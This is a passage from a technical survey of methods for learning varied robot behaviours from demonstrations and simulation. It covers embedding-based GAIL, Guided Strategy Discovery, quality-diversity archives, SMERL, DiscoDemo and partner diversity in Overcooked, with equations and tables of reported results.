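Wang and colleagues get varied behavior without rewarding differences. They train an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a whole demonstration into a short list of numbers $z$, called an embedding, and others reconstruct the states and actions from it. The policy and GAIL's discriminator then receive $z$, so each demonstration has its own reward and the policy has to imitate the particular demonstration that produced $z$.

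With an ideal discriminator, training minimises the average divergence over the embeddings:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(P_E(\cdot\mid z),\,P_\pi(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big]$$

If $z$ encodes which side of the bowl the demonstration took, only one mode remains for each $z$. A policy that always goes left then scores 0 on half of the demonstrations and 0.69 on the other half, for an average of 0.35, up from 0.22 without the embedding. It also receives a separate reward signal whenever $z$ indicates the right-hand route. Unlike ACT, this policy still needs its encoder's output at run time to choose its behaviour.

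Wang and colleagues used trained controllers as demonstrators in their experiments. For a simulated two-legged walker, they recorded 1,200 demonstrations from 60 controllers with different speeds and styles. Plain GAIL blended these behaviours and produced far less variety. The policy with embeddings *reproduced the demonstrated modes* and could also imitate a new demonstration after the encoder had processed it once. On a simulated arm, embeddings between those of two demonstrations moved the hand to places between the two targets, which is some evidence of *new behaviours*. None of the experiments changed the surroundings.

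The practice phase with the discriminator also made a simulated humanoid fall less often. This fits the earlier finding that training on the policy's own states helps it recover from errors. The improvement doesn't show that variety helps, because the policy received embeddings both before and after that phase.

### Guided Strategy Discovery

A robot may need a behaviour between or beyond the demonstrated ones. For example, a user may want a four-legged robot to run at 2 or 4 metres per second when the demonstrations only show it running at 1 and 3. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja et al., 2025) found that InfoGAIL's diversity term doesn't reliably produce such behaviours, even with a continuous code instead of a few discrete ones.

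They illustrate the problem with a point that moves across a plane. Every demonstration starts at (−2, 0) and ends at (2, 0), but the height at which it crosses the middle varies between −1 and 1, and this is the useful variation. When they gave InfoGAIL's diversity term a large weight, $Q$ assigned very different codes to nearby positions close to the start. The policy could therefore earn the diversity reward through tiny differences in position there. Many of its paths bunched together, and others left the demonstrated area in no clear pattern.

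An existing remedy limits how quickly the guessed code can change. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the centre of $Q$'s guess and $d$ is the distance between two successive pairs of state and action, the rule is

$$\lVert \mu(s,a) - \mu(s',a')\rVert \;\le\; \lambda_C\, d$$

Tiny differences no longer bring much reward, so the policy has to spread out its paths. But it spreads them in every direction, and many paths in the example never headed for the goal. A robot arm meant to place a cup could be rewarded for moving it around in an empty corner of the room.

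The new method, Guided Strategy Discovery or GSD, restricts the reward to variation that matters for the task. It learns a *task-relevance* score $f(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and changes the rule to

$$f(s,a)\,\lVert \mu(s,a) - \mu(s',a')\rVert \;\le\; f(s,a)\,\lambda_C\, d\, f(s',a')$$

Suppose $\lambda_C = 1$ and $d = 0.5$. If the next pair has a relevance of 0.9, its code can differ from the previous one by up to 0.45. If its relevance is 0.02, the limit is 0.01, so $Q$ has to assign almost the same code as before. Visiting a pair with such low relevance no longer makes the code easier to guess, so the diversity term doesn't reward the policy for doing so.

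Training penalizes violations of the rule, and the factor $f(s,a)$ on both sides makes this penalty small when the current pair is irrelevant. If the factor were cancelled, irrelevant regions could get their own codes, and the policy would again be rewarded for visiting them.

To learn $f$, Sreeramdass and colleagues split the discriminator into a part that all behaviours share and a part that depends on the code $z$:

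$$D(s,a,z) = \sigma\big(\lambda_S\,[\,f(s,a) + g(s,a,z)\,] + b\big)$$

In this version, $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\lambda_S$ and $b$ adjust the scale. A penalty on $g^2$ keeps the code-dependent part small, so training puts as much as possible into $f$. $f$ is meant to be high both where all demonstrators go and throughout the areas where they differ, including the gaps between demonstrations. The experiments support the hypothesis that it is, but don't prove it.

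They tested *producing new behaviours* on three simulated tasks, each with one quantity that varied between demonstrations: a robot's running speed, the distance at which a car changes lanes to overtake, and the place where an arm puts down an object. They divided each range into five intervals. For interpolation, the policy trained on intervals 1, 3 and 5 and had to produce behaviours from 2 and 4. For extrapolation, it trained on 2 and 4 and had to produce 1 and 5. Each training interval had only five demonstrations, which came from scripts or trained policies.

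To score a policy, they drew up to 50 random codes, ran the policy with each, and recorded the gap between the desired value and the closest run. This gap, the *recovery error*, is 0.3 if the target speed is 5 metres per second and the closest run reaches 4.7. The table gives the average error with 50 codes. The last column compares GSD with the best rival, which is the best of five versions of InfoGAIL.

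| Quantity | Test | InfoGAIL | Best rival | GSD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | interpolation | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.052 | +6% |
| Speed (m/s) | extrapolation | 0.697 | 0.505 | 0.472 | −7% |
| Overtaking distance (m) | interpolation | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.53 | −46% |
| Overtaking distance (m) | extrapolation | 3.94 | 1.40 | 0.70 | −50% |
| Object position (cm) | interpolation | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −20% |
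| Object position (cm) | extrapolation | 6.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −18% |

Sreeramdass and colleagues report average reductions of 18.3% for interpolation and 24.6% for extrapolation, or about 21% overall. Most of the overall reduction comes from the overtaking task. On running speed, GSD performed about as well as the best competing method. The gains over plain InfoGAIL are much larger, but in three of the six rows the best competing method already included GSD's way of learning $f$.

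The 21% therefore measures how much closer the best of 50 attempts came to an undemonstrated value, not an increase in task success. The researchers measured task success separately, and it was about the same or better in all but one case. They also tuned each method's main settings on the test values, so the errors would probably be larger for values not used in tuning.

Diffusion policies and two other methods, none of which involved a diversity term or practice in the environment, interpolated the overtaking distance about as well as GSD. They were worse than GSD at extrapolating it, and at both interpolation and extrapolation in the other two tasks.

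In a further experiment, a human expert demonstrated ten table tennis strokes, five pushes and five lobs, by guiding a real robot arm, and the policies then practised in simulation. GSD returned the ball more often than the InfoGAIL versions and sent it to a wider range of heights. The experiment again tested new behaviours, with the ball launched in nearly the same way every time. The researchers haven't tested the method with several varying quantities at once or with camera images.

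### Archives of different policies

*Quality diversity* methods keep a collection of policies instead of one policy with a code. The engineer first chooses measures of behaviour. For a two-legged robot, these could be the share of time that each foot touches the ground. Dividing each measure into 50 ranges gives an archive of 2,500 cells, and each cell stores the best policy found with that combination. The objective is to maximise the total reward of all the stored policies:

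$$\max_{\{\theta_i\}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of cells and $f(\theta_i)$ is the reward the policy in cell $i$ earns. The total is the *QD-score*, and the archive's *coverage* is the percentage of cells that contain a policy.

In imitation learning, the reward that guides the search has to come from the demonstrations. A discriminator trained on a few demonstrations gives high rewards only to behaviours like those, so a hopping gait may work well but score badly because no demonstration included hopping. *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "behavior-overfitted reward". The overfitting is in the learned reward, and its symptom is a lack of variety. Failing with a new tablecloth is a different fault, although it also comes from narrow demonstrations.

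Their method, Wasserstein quality diversity imitation, makes two changes to address this. The discriminator receives the current measure as an extra input, so that it can judge different behaviours by different standards. The policy also earns a bonus for rare measures:

$$r_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{1 + p}$$

where $p$ is the share of all visits so far that fell in the current cell. If both feet have been on the ground in 60% of recorded steps, being in that position again earns 0.63. A position from 5% of the steps earns 0.95. The "Wasserstein" part makes training more stable. An autoencoder compresses the behaviour, and the discriminator compares the compressed versions using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

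Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, use a simpler bonus. If a whole run lands in an empty cell of the archive, every step of it earns an extra reward $q$:

$$r_{\text{EBC}} = \begin{cases} q & \text{if the cell is empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once the cell has a policy, the bonus disappears and the search can concentrate on improving that policy. The experiments used $q = 2$ and added the bonus to GAIL and to two methods with different discriminators, VAIL and DiffAIL.

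Both studies used three simulated robots, with four demonstrations for each. The researchers took the demonstrations from the best 500 policies in an archive trained on the task's true reward, choosing ones that differed as much as possible. The table shows QD-scores in millions.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 2.02 | 2.47 | 1.86 |
| GAIL with curiosity bonus | 2.64 | 3.42 | 5.31 |
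| VAIL | 3.62 | 2.40 | 5.09 |
| VAIL with curiosity bonus | 3.78 | 3.19 | 7.26 |
| DiffAIL | 4.02 | 1.71 | 3.56 |
| DiffAIL with curiosity bonus | 3.99 | 2.93 | 8.92 |
| Wasserstein method without its bonus | 3.79 | 2.37 | 3.54 |
| Wasserstein method | 3.80 | 3.07 | 6.40 |
| True reward (Yu and colleagues) | 6.75 | 3.64 | 5.71 |
| True reward (Wan and colleagues) | 6.54 | 3.66 | 7.38 |

The bonuses clearly helped on the humanoid and mostly helped on the walker, but made no reliable difference on HalfCheetah, where most runs already filled nearly all of the archive without a bonus. The curiosity bonus produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the nine comparisons with and without it.

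A higher QD-score can mean more policies or better ones. For VAIL on the humanoid, coverage rose from 66% to 98% while the average reward per policy fell slightly, so the gain came entirely from filling more cells. For DiffAIL, the average reward doubled. The best single policy sometimes got worse, which would matter to someone who needs only one good policy. With GAIL on HalfCheetah, the best policy's reward fell from 5,115 to 2,770.

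Both studies report humanoid scores above those of a search using the true reward. The comparison is weak because that search scored 5.71 million in one study and 7.38 million in the other, with a standard deviation of 2.37 million. The Wasserstein method's 6.40 million beats only the lower score. The original search had also explored too little. When Wan and colleagues added their bonus to the true reward, the result beat all the imitation methods on every measure except coverage.

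They also used the true reward to decide which policies to keep in the archive, because errors in the learned reward would otherwise build up. This makes the method hard to apply to tasks like placing a cup, where engineers often choose imitation because they have no good reward.

Varied demonstrations still helped when GAIL included the curiosity bonus. On the humanoid, this method scored 5.70 million with four varied demonstrations but 4.07 million with four similar ones, even though the similar ones had the highest rewards. Using ten varied demonstrations instead of four barely changed the score.

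These scores measure new behaviours. Wan and colleagues also tested the archives in unfamiliar settings by adding hurdles of up to 50 centimetres, weakening the humanoid's left knee, and changing the walker's friction with the ground. Without retraining, archives built with the bonus did as well as or better than those built by plain GAIL.

This is the most direct test of performance in unfamiliar settings among these methods, but it doesn't show that any one policy became more robust. For each change, the researchers tried every policy in the archive and kept the one that earned the most reward. A full archive based on foot contact holds about 2,450 policies, so a real robot with a damaged knee might fall many hundreds of times before it found a usable gait. The experiment compared two archives, and the one with more kinds of behaviour had more chances to contain a suitable policy. Neither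 archive was compared with one policy trained to be robust, for example by practising under varied friction.

### How D3IL scores diversity

Each cell that a quality diversity archive fills adds to its score, but testing a single policy requires measuring how evenly it uses the possible ways of doing a task. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing et al., 2024) provides a simulated benchmark for this, called D3IL, with human demonstrations of tasks whose solutions can be counted. In one task, a robot arm can pass six obstacles in 24 ways, and the dataset contains four demonstrations of each. In another, the arm can stack three blocks in six orders.

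Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of possible ways and $\pi(\beta)$ the share of the policy's runs that use way $\beta$. The *behaviour entropy* is

$$-\sum_{\beta\in\mathcal{B}} \pi(\beta)\,\log_{|\mathcal{B}|}\pi(\beta)$$

The score is 0 if the policy always does the task the same way and 1 if it uses all the ways equally often. A policy that uses 12 of the 24 routes equally often scores 0.78, so a policy can lose half the routes and still score fairly high.

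A policy could also score 1 by always passing the bowl on the left from some starting positions and always on the right from others. To detect this, Jia and colleagues calculate the entropy separately for each starting position and average the results. This *conditional* entropy would be 0 for such a policy, because the cup's position determines the route.

The table compares their versions of ACT and two diffusion policies, all trained on exact object positions. Each entry gives the success rate, then the entropy.

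| Task | ACT | Diffusion with action chunks | BESO (diffusion, single actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into position | 89%, 0.03 | 85%, 0.75 | 86%, 0.71 |
| Pushing two blocks to targets | 95%, 0.07 | 92%, 0.86 | 79%, 0.87 |
| Stacking the first block | 31%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.76 | 91%, 0.38 |

ACT had the highest success rate on both pushing tasks, with almost no variety in its behavior. On stacking, BESO succeeded far more often than the diffusion policy with chunks, although BESO's entropy was half as high. None of these policies was trained with a diversity objective.

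D3IL tests *reproducing demonstrated modes*. The objects start in new positions, but from the same range as in the demonstrations, and the main results include no new objects, surroundings or physics. Even a perfect entropy score wouldn't predict how a policy performs outside those conditions. If a box blocks the left-hand route round the bowl, a policy that ignores the box and picks a side at random has an entropy of 1 but fails half the time, while one that always goes right has an entropy of 0 and never fails. To benefit from having learned both routes, a policy has to detect the box and choose the clear side, or try the other side after a collision, and the entropy score measures neither ability.

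## Using a diversity objective to generate demonstrations

A robot that has learned two routes around a bowl can try the second if the first is blocked. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces SMERL, a method based on this idea. SMERL uses reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, to learn several solutions in a single environment, with a latent code to select among them. More recent work uses similar training in a simulator to produce demonstrations, which another policy then imitates.

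### Several solutions to one task

SMERL borrows its diversity reward from DIAYN (short for "Diversity is all you need"), a method that trains a policy without any task reward. Like InfoGAIL, it rewards the policy when a network $q$ can guess the code $z$, here from the states the policy visits. In state $s$ the policy earns

$$r_{\text{div}} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. With five equally likely codes, the reward is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if the network is certain of the right code and zero if it has no idea. DIAYN lacks InfoGAIL's discriminator, so its policies differ from one another but only occasionally solve a task.

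SMERL therefore adds a condition. Let $R(z)$ be the average total reward, or *return*, that the policy earns in the task with code $z$, and let $R^*$ be the best possible return. The aim is

$$\max_\theta \; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{such that} \quad R(z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z$$

In practice, every run receives the task reward, and a run also receives the diversity reward, weighted by $\alpha$, if its return is at least $R^* - \varepsilon$, where $R^*$ is the best return. If $R^*$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 10, a run that scores 92 receives both rewards and a run that scores 85 receives only the task reward. Kumar and colleagues estimate $R^*$ by first training an ordinary policy on the same task.

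When the environment changes, the robot tries each code once and keeps the one with the highest return.

### What SMERL guarantees

The guarantee covers a changed environment if the best policy for it meets two conditions. The policy's return in the original environment must be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum there, and the policy must produce the same runs in both environments. A box that blocks the shorter route round the bowl meets these conditions if taking the longer route lowers the return by at most $\varepsilon$. A heavier cup generally doesn't, because the same policy then moves the arm differently.

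For discrete states and actions, Kumar and colleagues prove that SMERL's objective yields a set of policies that includes the best one for every such environment. The proof requires at least as many codes as there are deterministic policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which is usually a very large number. If two actions are equally good in each of 50 states, there are already about $10^{15}$ such policies. The main experiments used only five codes, so the theorem gives a reason to expect some robustness in them but doesn't guarantee it.

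Those experiments used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to reach a target, while a walker and a hopper had to move at a set speed. After training, the researchers added an obstacle, briefly pushed a joint, or temporarily switched off some of the motors. In all nine combinations of robot and disturbance, SMERL was at least as robust as five policies trained without the diversity reward. Every method failed in most of the tests with very large disturbances. Adding the task and diversity rewards together without SMERL's condition gave similar or worse results than SMERL in most cases, but it did better when some of the walker's motors were switched off.

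The next table shows the return of each code in one training run on HalfCheetah, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Size of the push | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Code 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

Without a push, code 5 performed best and code 3 performed worst. But code 5 was second worst at a push of 300, and code 3 was best at 500, so trying every code helped. With obstacles, code 5 was best at every height, so trying the others did not help.

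SMERL's results also depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, which Kumar and colleagues chose using one of the obstacle tests. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which presents a rival method, reports that SMERL needs significant tuning and that it is difficult for SMERL to match DOMiNO across all the tasks and changes tested.

Like the earlier tests of archives, these measure a set of policies plus a search through it, not the robustness of any single policy.

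### From the deployed policy to its training data

A team can move the search into a simulator by training a generator there to solve the task in several ways. The team then records the successful runs as demonstrations and uses behaviour cloning to train one policy on them. That policy takes camera images as input and never has to choose a code.

SMERL's robot benefits from diversity because it can switch to another solution. A policy cloned from diverse demonstrations may instead benefit because several solutions pass through more states than one does, so a small error is more likely to leave the arm in a state the demonstrations covered. The earlier objection that diversity objectives send the arm to new places without supplying the demonstrator's action there doesn't apply here, because the generator is the demonstrator.

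Demonstrations generated by reinforcement learning can help even without a diversity term. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose robot policies on these demonstrations and report success rates up to 40% higher than with human demonstrations. They attribute the gain to better actions and wider coverage of states. A fair test of a diversity term therefore has to compare two generators trained by reinforcement learning, one with the term and one without.

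### Discover, Learn and Reinforce

*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) generates data for pretraining VLAs. It first explains why adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward works badly when the robot earns a task reward only on success. With three codes, the policy earns a diversity reward of up to $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ at every step where the state clearly identifies the code. Over 200 steps, this can add up to 220 times the diversity reward's weight, while completing the task earns 1. In a state the policy has never visited, the network can't distinguish the codes, so the diversity reward is about zero. Exploring therefore lowers the reward immediately, which gives the policy an incentive to stay in familiar states. The policy can also earn the diversity reward by reaching for a different wrong place with each code.

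Their method avoids the conflict by separating the two goals:

1. *Discover.* An encoder sorts the states in human demonstrations of a task into three patterns.
2. *Learn.* A small policy learns by behaviour cloning to act according to each pattern, with the pattern as its latent code.
3. *Reinforce.* Reinforcement learning improves the policy under each code, using only the reward for success.

The encoder labels individual states, so it could in principle separate stages of a task instead of ways of doing it. But the trained policies did show different strategies. For example, to fit a book into an upright caddy, the arm turned it clockwise with one code and anticlockwise with another.

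The third stage has no diversity reward, so the codes could all drift towards the same solution. Let $\delta_0$ be the chance, after the second stage, that a run with one code succeeds by following another code's pattern. Yang and colleagues prove that this chance stays below $\delta_0 + \sqrt{E/2}$ if later training changes the distribution of runs by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $E$. An $E$ of 0.02 already adds 0.1 to the bound, yet over a 200-step run it allows an average of only 0.0001 per step. Training that improves a weak policy is likely to change it by more than that, so the evidence that the codes keep their separate patterns comes mostly from the experiments.

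Yang and colleagues pretrained two VLAs on generated data for 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on human demonstrations from four other LIBERO suites and tested it with 50 rollouts per task. The baseline data came from a generator that started from the same human demonstrations but had no codes. The table gives average success.

| Pretraining data | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA |
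|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, no codes | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Discover, Learn and Reinforce | 16.5% | 16.7% |

The datasets were about the same size, so the gains of 3 and 7 percentage points came from what the data contained. All the success rates are low for LIBERO, where fully trained models often exceed 90%, and the averages have no measure of spread. The patterns came from the human demonstrations, so this method preserves variety more than it creates it.

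As the analysis predicts, a version that added the diversity reward to every run produced varied movements on a drawer-closing task but did not reliably close the drawer. VLAs pretrained on its data did worse than those pretrained on data from the three-stage method.

### How DiscoDemo generates demonstrations

*DISCODEMO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the diversity reward throughout training but gives it only to successful runs. Its method, DiscoDemo, has six parts and starts from 20 human demonstrations of each task and a simulated copy of the robot's workspace.

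The generator trains with a **reverse curriculum**. Each run first starts near the end of a human demonstration, for example with the banana already above the bowl. Once the generator succeeds in nine of the last ten attempts from there, the starting point moves back by 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds. When it can complete the task from the beginning of half the demonstrations, training switches to random starting positions. The simulator runs 2,048 copies of the task at once. In a test on an earlier version of the banana task, working back through the demonstrations took 29 minutes, compared with 8.2 hours for an older method with one copy per demonstration.

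The generator receives a latent code $z$ of three random numbers, which stays fixed throughout a run. It also receives the exact positions of the objects, which the final policy will not have.

**A diversity reward.** This comes from METRA, another method for learning varied skills. A network $\phi$ turns each state into three numbers, and each step earns

$$r_{\text{div}} = \langle \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t),\, z\rangle$$

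The brackets mean that corresponding numbers are multiplied and the products added. Suppose a step changes $\phi$ by (0.5, 0.2, 0). The step earns 0.5 with the code (1, 0, 0) and loses 0.5 with (−1, 0, 0), so the two codes push the arm towards different states. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make these rewards large but limits how far $\phi$ can change in one step. A large difference in $\phi$ therefore takes many steps to build up under METRA, whereas DIAYN can give the full reward for a difference of a millimetre if the network detects it.

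If training simply added up these rewards, the middle terms would cancel and only the first and last states would matter. But it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, which gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\langle \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t),\, z\rangle = \langle \bar\phi - \phi(s_0),\, z\rangle$$

where $\bar\phi$ is a weighted average of $\phi$ over all the states after the first. In a run of 180 steps, about 83% of the weight falls on states before the last one. Different routes can therefore earn different rewards even if they all leave the banana in the same place.

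**Success gating.** The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - r_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\, y(\tau)\, r_{\text{div}}$$

where $r_{\text{safe}}$ penalises harmful contact and $y(\tau)$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. Since the outcome isn't known until the end, the program records it and applies the diversity reward afterwards. SMERL's gate requires a return close to the best, but this one requires only success.

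Without the gate on the diversity reward, DiscoDemo's generator failed to learn the task. SMERL's ungated baseline did reasonably well in some tests, perhaps because the robots in those tests received a task reward at every step. DiscoDemo's generator receives a reward of 1 at the end of a successful run and nothing otherwise, so an ungated diversity reward easily outweighs the task reward.

**Filtering.** The trained generator performs the task from random starting positions, with a new code for each run. The program discards runs that fail or involve excessive contact forces. The safety penalty in training raised the share of successful banana runs that met the contact-force limit from 31% to 50%.

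**Behaviour cloning.** The simulator renders camera images for 3,000 of the remaining runs. These runs become the demonstrations for fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$, which receives the images and the robot's joint and gripper positions but not the code.

### Results with and without the diversity term

Park and colleagues tested four tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, stacking two cubes, and inserting each of two differently shaped pegs. They compared DiscoDemo with seven other sources of demonstrations. The strongest alternative on average was DiscoDemo's generator with the diversity weight $\alpha$ set to zero, so comparing DiscoDemo with it also isolates the effect of the diversity term.

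The table shows success after fine-tuning on data from the two generators, with a weight of 0.3 for DiscoDemo. The simulated figures average three fine-tuning runs with 50 rollouts each. On the real arm, the researchers tested one fine-tuned policy, chosen in advance, per task and data source, with 20 trials.

| Task | Simulation, $\alpha = 0$ | Simulation, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Real arm, $\alpha = 0$ | Real arm, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
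|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana in bowl | 73% | 85% | 9/20 | 18/20 |
| Stacking cubes | 29% | 57% | 7/20 | 15/20 |
| Round peg | 39% | 61% | 9/20 | 16/20 |
| Other peg | 21% | 45% | 6/20 | 13/20 |
| Average | 40% | 62% | 39% | 78% |

On the real arm, the two totals were 62 and 31 successes in 80 trials each. With the tasks pooled, Newcombe's interval for the difference is 24 to 51 percentage points, so chance variation in the trials is unlikely to explain it. The policies had trained only on simulated data for these tasks, so the real-arm trials also tested how well they handled different images and physics.

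There is more uncertainty about the generators, because each source supplied one dataset per task and the three simulated runs repeat the fine-tuning on that same dataset. Another training run with $\alpha = 0$ might have produced a solution that was easier or harder to imitate, and these results don't show how much that matters.

DiscoDemo's advantage over other sources of demonstrations also varied by task. For stacking cubes in simulation, MimicGen, which adapts pieces of human demonstrations to new object positions, reached 49%. For the second peg, ExpertGen, which uses reinforcement learning to steer a pretrained policy, reached 36%. Picking the best alternative for each task would give an average of 49% in simulation, 13 points below DiscoDemo. Training on the 20 human demonstrations alone gave almost no successes, but this compares 20 demonstrations with 3,000.

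The policy trained on varied data was sometimes slower. In successful simulated runs, it took 9.3 seconds to stack the cubes, compared with 5.1 seconds without the diversity term. It was slightly faster on the second peg.

As the diversity weight $\alpha$ increased, the generator's solutions became more varied, but average success after fine-tuning peaked at an intermediate weight. The best weight ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the task, and was 1 for the round peg. A team could therefore benefit from tuning the weight for its own task, but it would have to train several generators to do so.

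### Variety in one scene and coverage of the dataset

Park and colleagues also asked which property of the demonstrations predicted success. They compared the movements of the object and the gripper and calculated an effective number of different demonstrations, much as Sirigiri and colleagues did. They measured *diversity* on runs that all started from the same scene and *coverage* on samples from the whole dataset, which included many starting positions.

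Coverage predicted success after fine-tuning better than diversity did. Across seven generators, its rank correlation with success was 0.86 on the banana task and 0.79 on stacking, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for diversity. On the pegs, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.43 for coverage and 0.50 and 0.18 for diversity. With only seven generators, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the ranking of the two measures is tentative. On stacking, one source scored higher than DiscoDemo on both measures but produced a less successful policy.

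The result still fits the theory better than a simple preference for many routes would, because ten ways of reaching a banana in one position help a cloned policy mainly if they add states it might enter by mistake.

### Adding DAgger and DART

A diversity objective could be redundant if the team can also collect corrections. To test this, Park and colleagues applied DAgger and DART to the data from both generators. The generator acted as the expert, so the corrections took no human time. For DART, they fixed the size of the noise instead of matching it to the policy's errors.

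Both methods substantially improved the policies trained without the diversity term. They also improved the policies trained on varied data, which still outperformed the others after the same type of correction. Varied solutions and examples of recovery evidently each provided a benefit that the other didn't.

### Why path variety helped here and hurt elsewhere

Luo and colleagues found that varied paths made fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ worse at stacking cubes. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of model, also on stacking, and their diversity term nearly doubled its success in simulation. Several differences between the studies could explain this, but no experiment has separated them.

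The kind of variety may have been different. In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, a motion planner added variety by taking the gripper on wider detours. DiscoDemo's generator can vary anything in the state, including how it grasps an object and positions its joints, and discounting rewards finishing quickly. Its variety may therefore include more states that a policy reaches by mistake. The explanation can't simply be that DiscoDemo's routes conflict less, because its policy doesn't receive the code either and has to learn different actions from the same starting image.

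The demonstrations without added variety may also have differed. Reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0$ tends to settle on one narrow solution. If the planner's direct paths already covered more of the nearby states, Luo and colleagues' demonstrations would have been closer to the best level of variety, or beyond it, before any variety was added.

Another possibility is Luo and colleagues' rule that a policy with a low success rate can benefit from more variety. Without the diversity term, Park and colleagues' policies succeeded in only 21% to 73% of simulated rollouts, and adding the term helped least on the banana task, where success was already highest. But on the real arm, the banana task had the largest gain, so support for the rule is mixed.

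Dataset size is a less convincing explanation. DiscoDemo's 3,000 demonstrations may contain enough examples of each route, while Luo and colleagues used at most 1,000. But in Luo and colleagues' experiments with diffusion policies, larger datasets worked better with less variety.

Both studies found that too much variety reduces success, but perhaps for different reasons. Luo and colleagues attribute this to conflicting routes in the demonstrations, and Park and colleagues to a generator that completes the task less reliably when the diversity weight is high. Fine-tuning one copy of a model on planned detours and another on an equal number of DiscoDemo runs, matched for Geometric Entropy, would test whether the source of the variety matters.

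### What the method needs

DiscoDemo needs an accurate simulator that reports exact positions and can restart from any chosen state. It also needs a program that checks whether a run succeeded. Placing a cup on a saucer is a well-suited task because the simulator can check that the cup is upright and in the right place. Folding a shirt would be harder because cloth is difficult to simulate and "neatly folded" is difficult to define.

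The tests so far cover four tabletop tasks in simple scenes, with no new objects or rooms. The simulated tests used starting positions from the same range as the training data. A team that wants the cup policy to work in unfamiliar kitchens would still have to vary the kitchens, in the simulator or in real recordings.

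## Training with varied partners when human data are scarce

DiscoDemo's generator produces varied behavior for another policy to copy. Varied policies can also serve as practice partners for an agent that must cooperate with people it has never met. For example, a robot may have to take wet cups from whoever is washing up, and each person hands them over differently. Recording many pairs of people working together is expensive, so several research groups have replaced some or all of the human data with artificial partners.

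### Overfitting to a partner

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup in a dish. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a player moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of it.

The usual way to train an agent without human data is *self-play*, in which it practises with a copy of itself. The copies settle on a convention, such as always walking clockwise, and the agent then collides with a partner who walks the other way. Let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the average score when an agent with policy $\pi$ plays with a partner whose policy is $\mu$. Self-play maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$, but a useful agent needs a high $J(\pi,\mu)$ when $\mu$ is the policy of an unfamiliar person.

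### A cloned human as the partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and collected 12 to 17 long games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a behaviour-cloned model of a human player on half of the games, and a second clone for testing on the other half. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner.

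In a test with 60 people, the clone-trained agent scored higher than agents trained without human data in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. It was also more flexible. In one kitchen, the self-play agent waited at its usual pot while the person filled the other one, but the clone-trained agent had learned to use both pots.

The clone was a crude model of human play. It sometimes got stuck walking into the other player, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same place. It predicted people poorly in two kitchens, which probably limited the agent there. It also didn't adapt to its partner during a game, as real people do, so the agent couldn't learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt.

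The gain might have come from the clone's randomness, which exposes the agent to more states, rather than from its resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because an agent trained in a population had the same faults as the self-play agent. But that population had only three members, which may have ended up playing alike.

### Populations of artificial partners

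Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a much larger population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seeds. It keeps three checkpoints of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then practises with all 96 partners, whose policies no longer change:

$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{c=1}^{3} J(\pi,\mu_{i,c})$$

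Different seeds lead to different conventions, and the early checkpoints represent less skilled players. Training uses no diversity objective. Without the early checkpoints, average deliveries with a cloned human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Average deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 seeds to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

The researchers also tested the agents with 114 people, and this comparison did include a clone-trained agent. Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than every rival, and people preferred it, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent ($p = 0.047$). However, the clone had little data to learn from, because Strouse and colleagues collected five human games per kitchen, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and split them between two clones.

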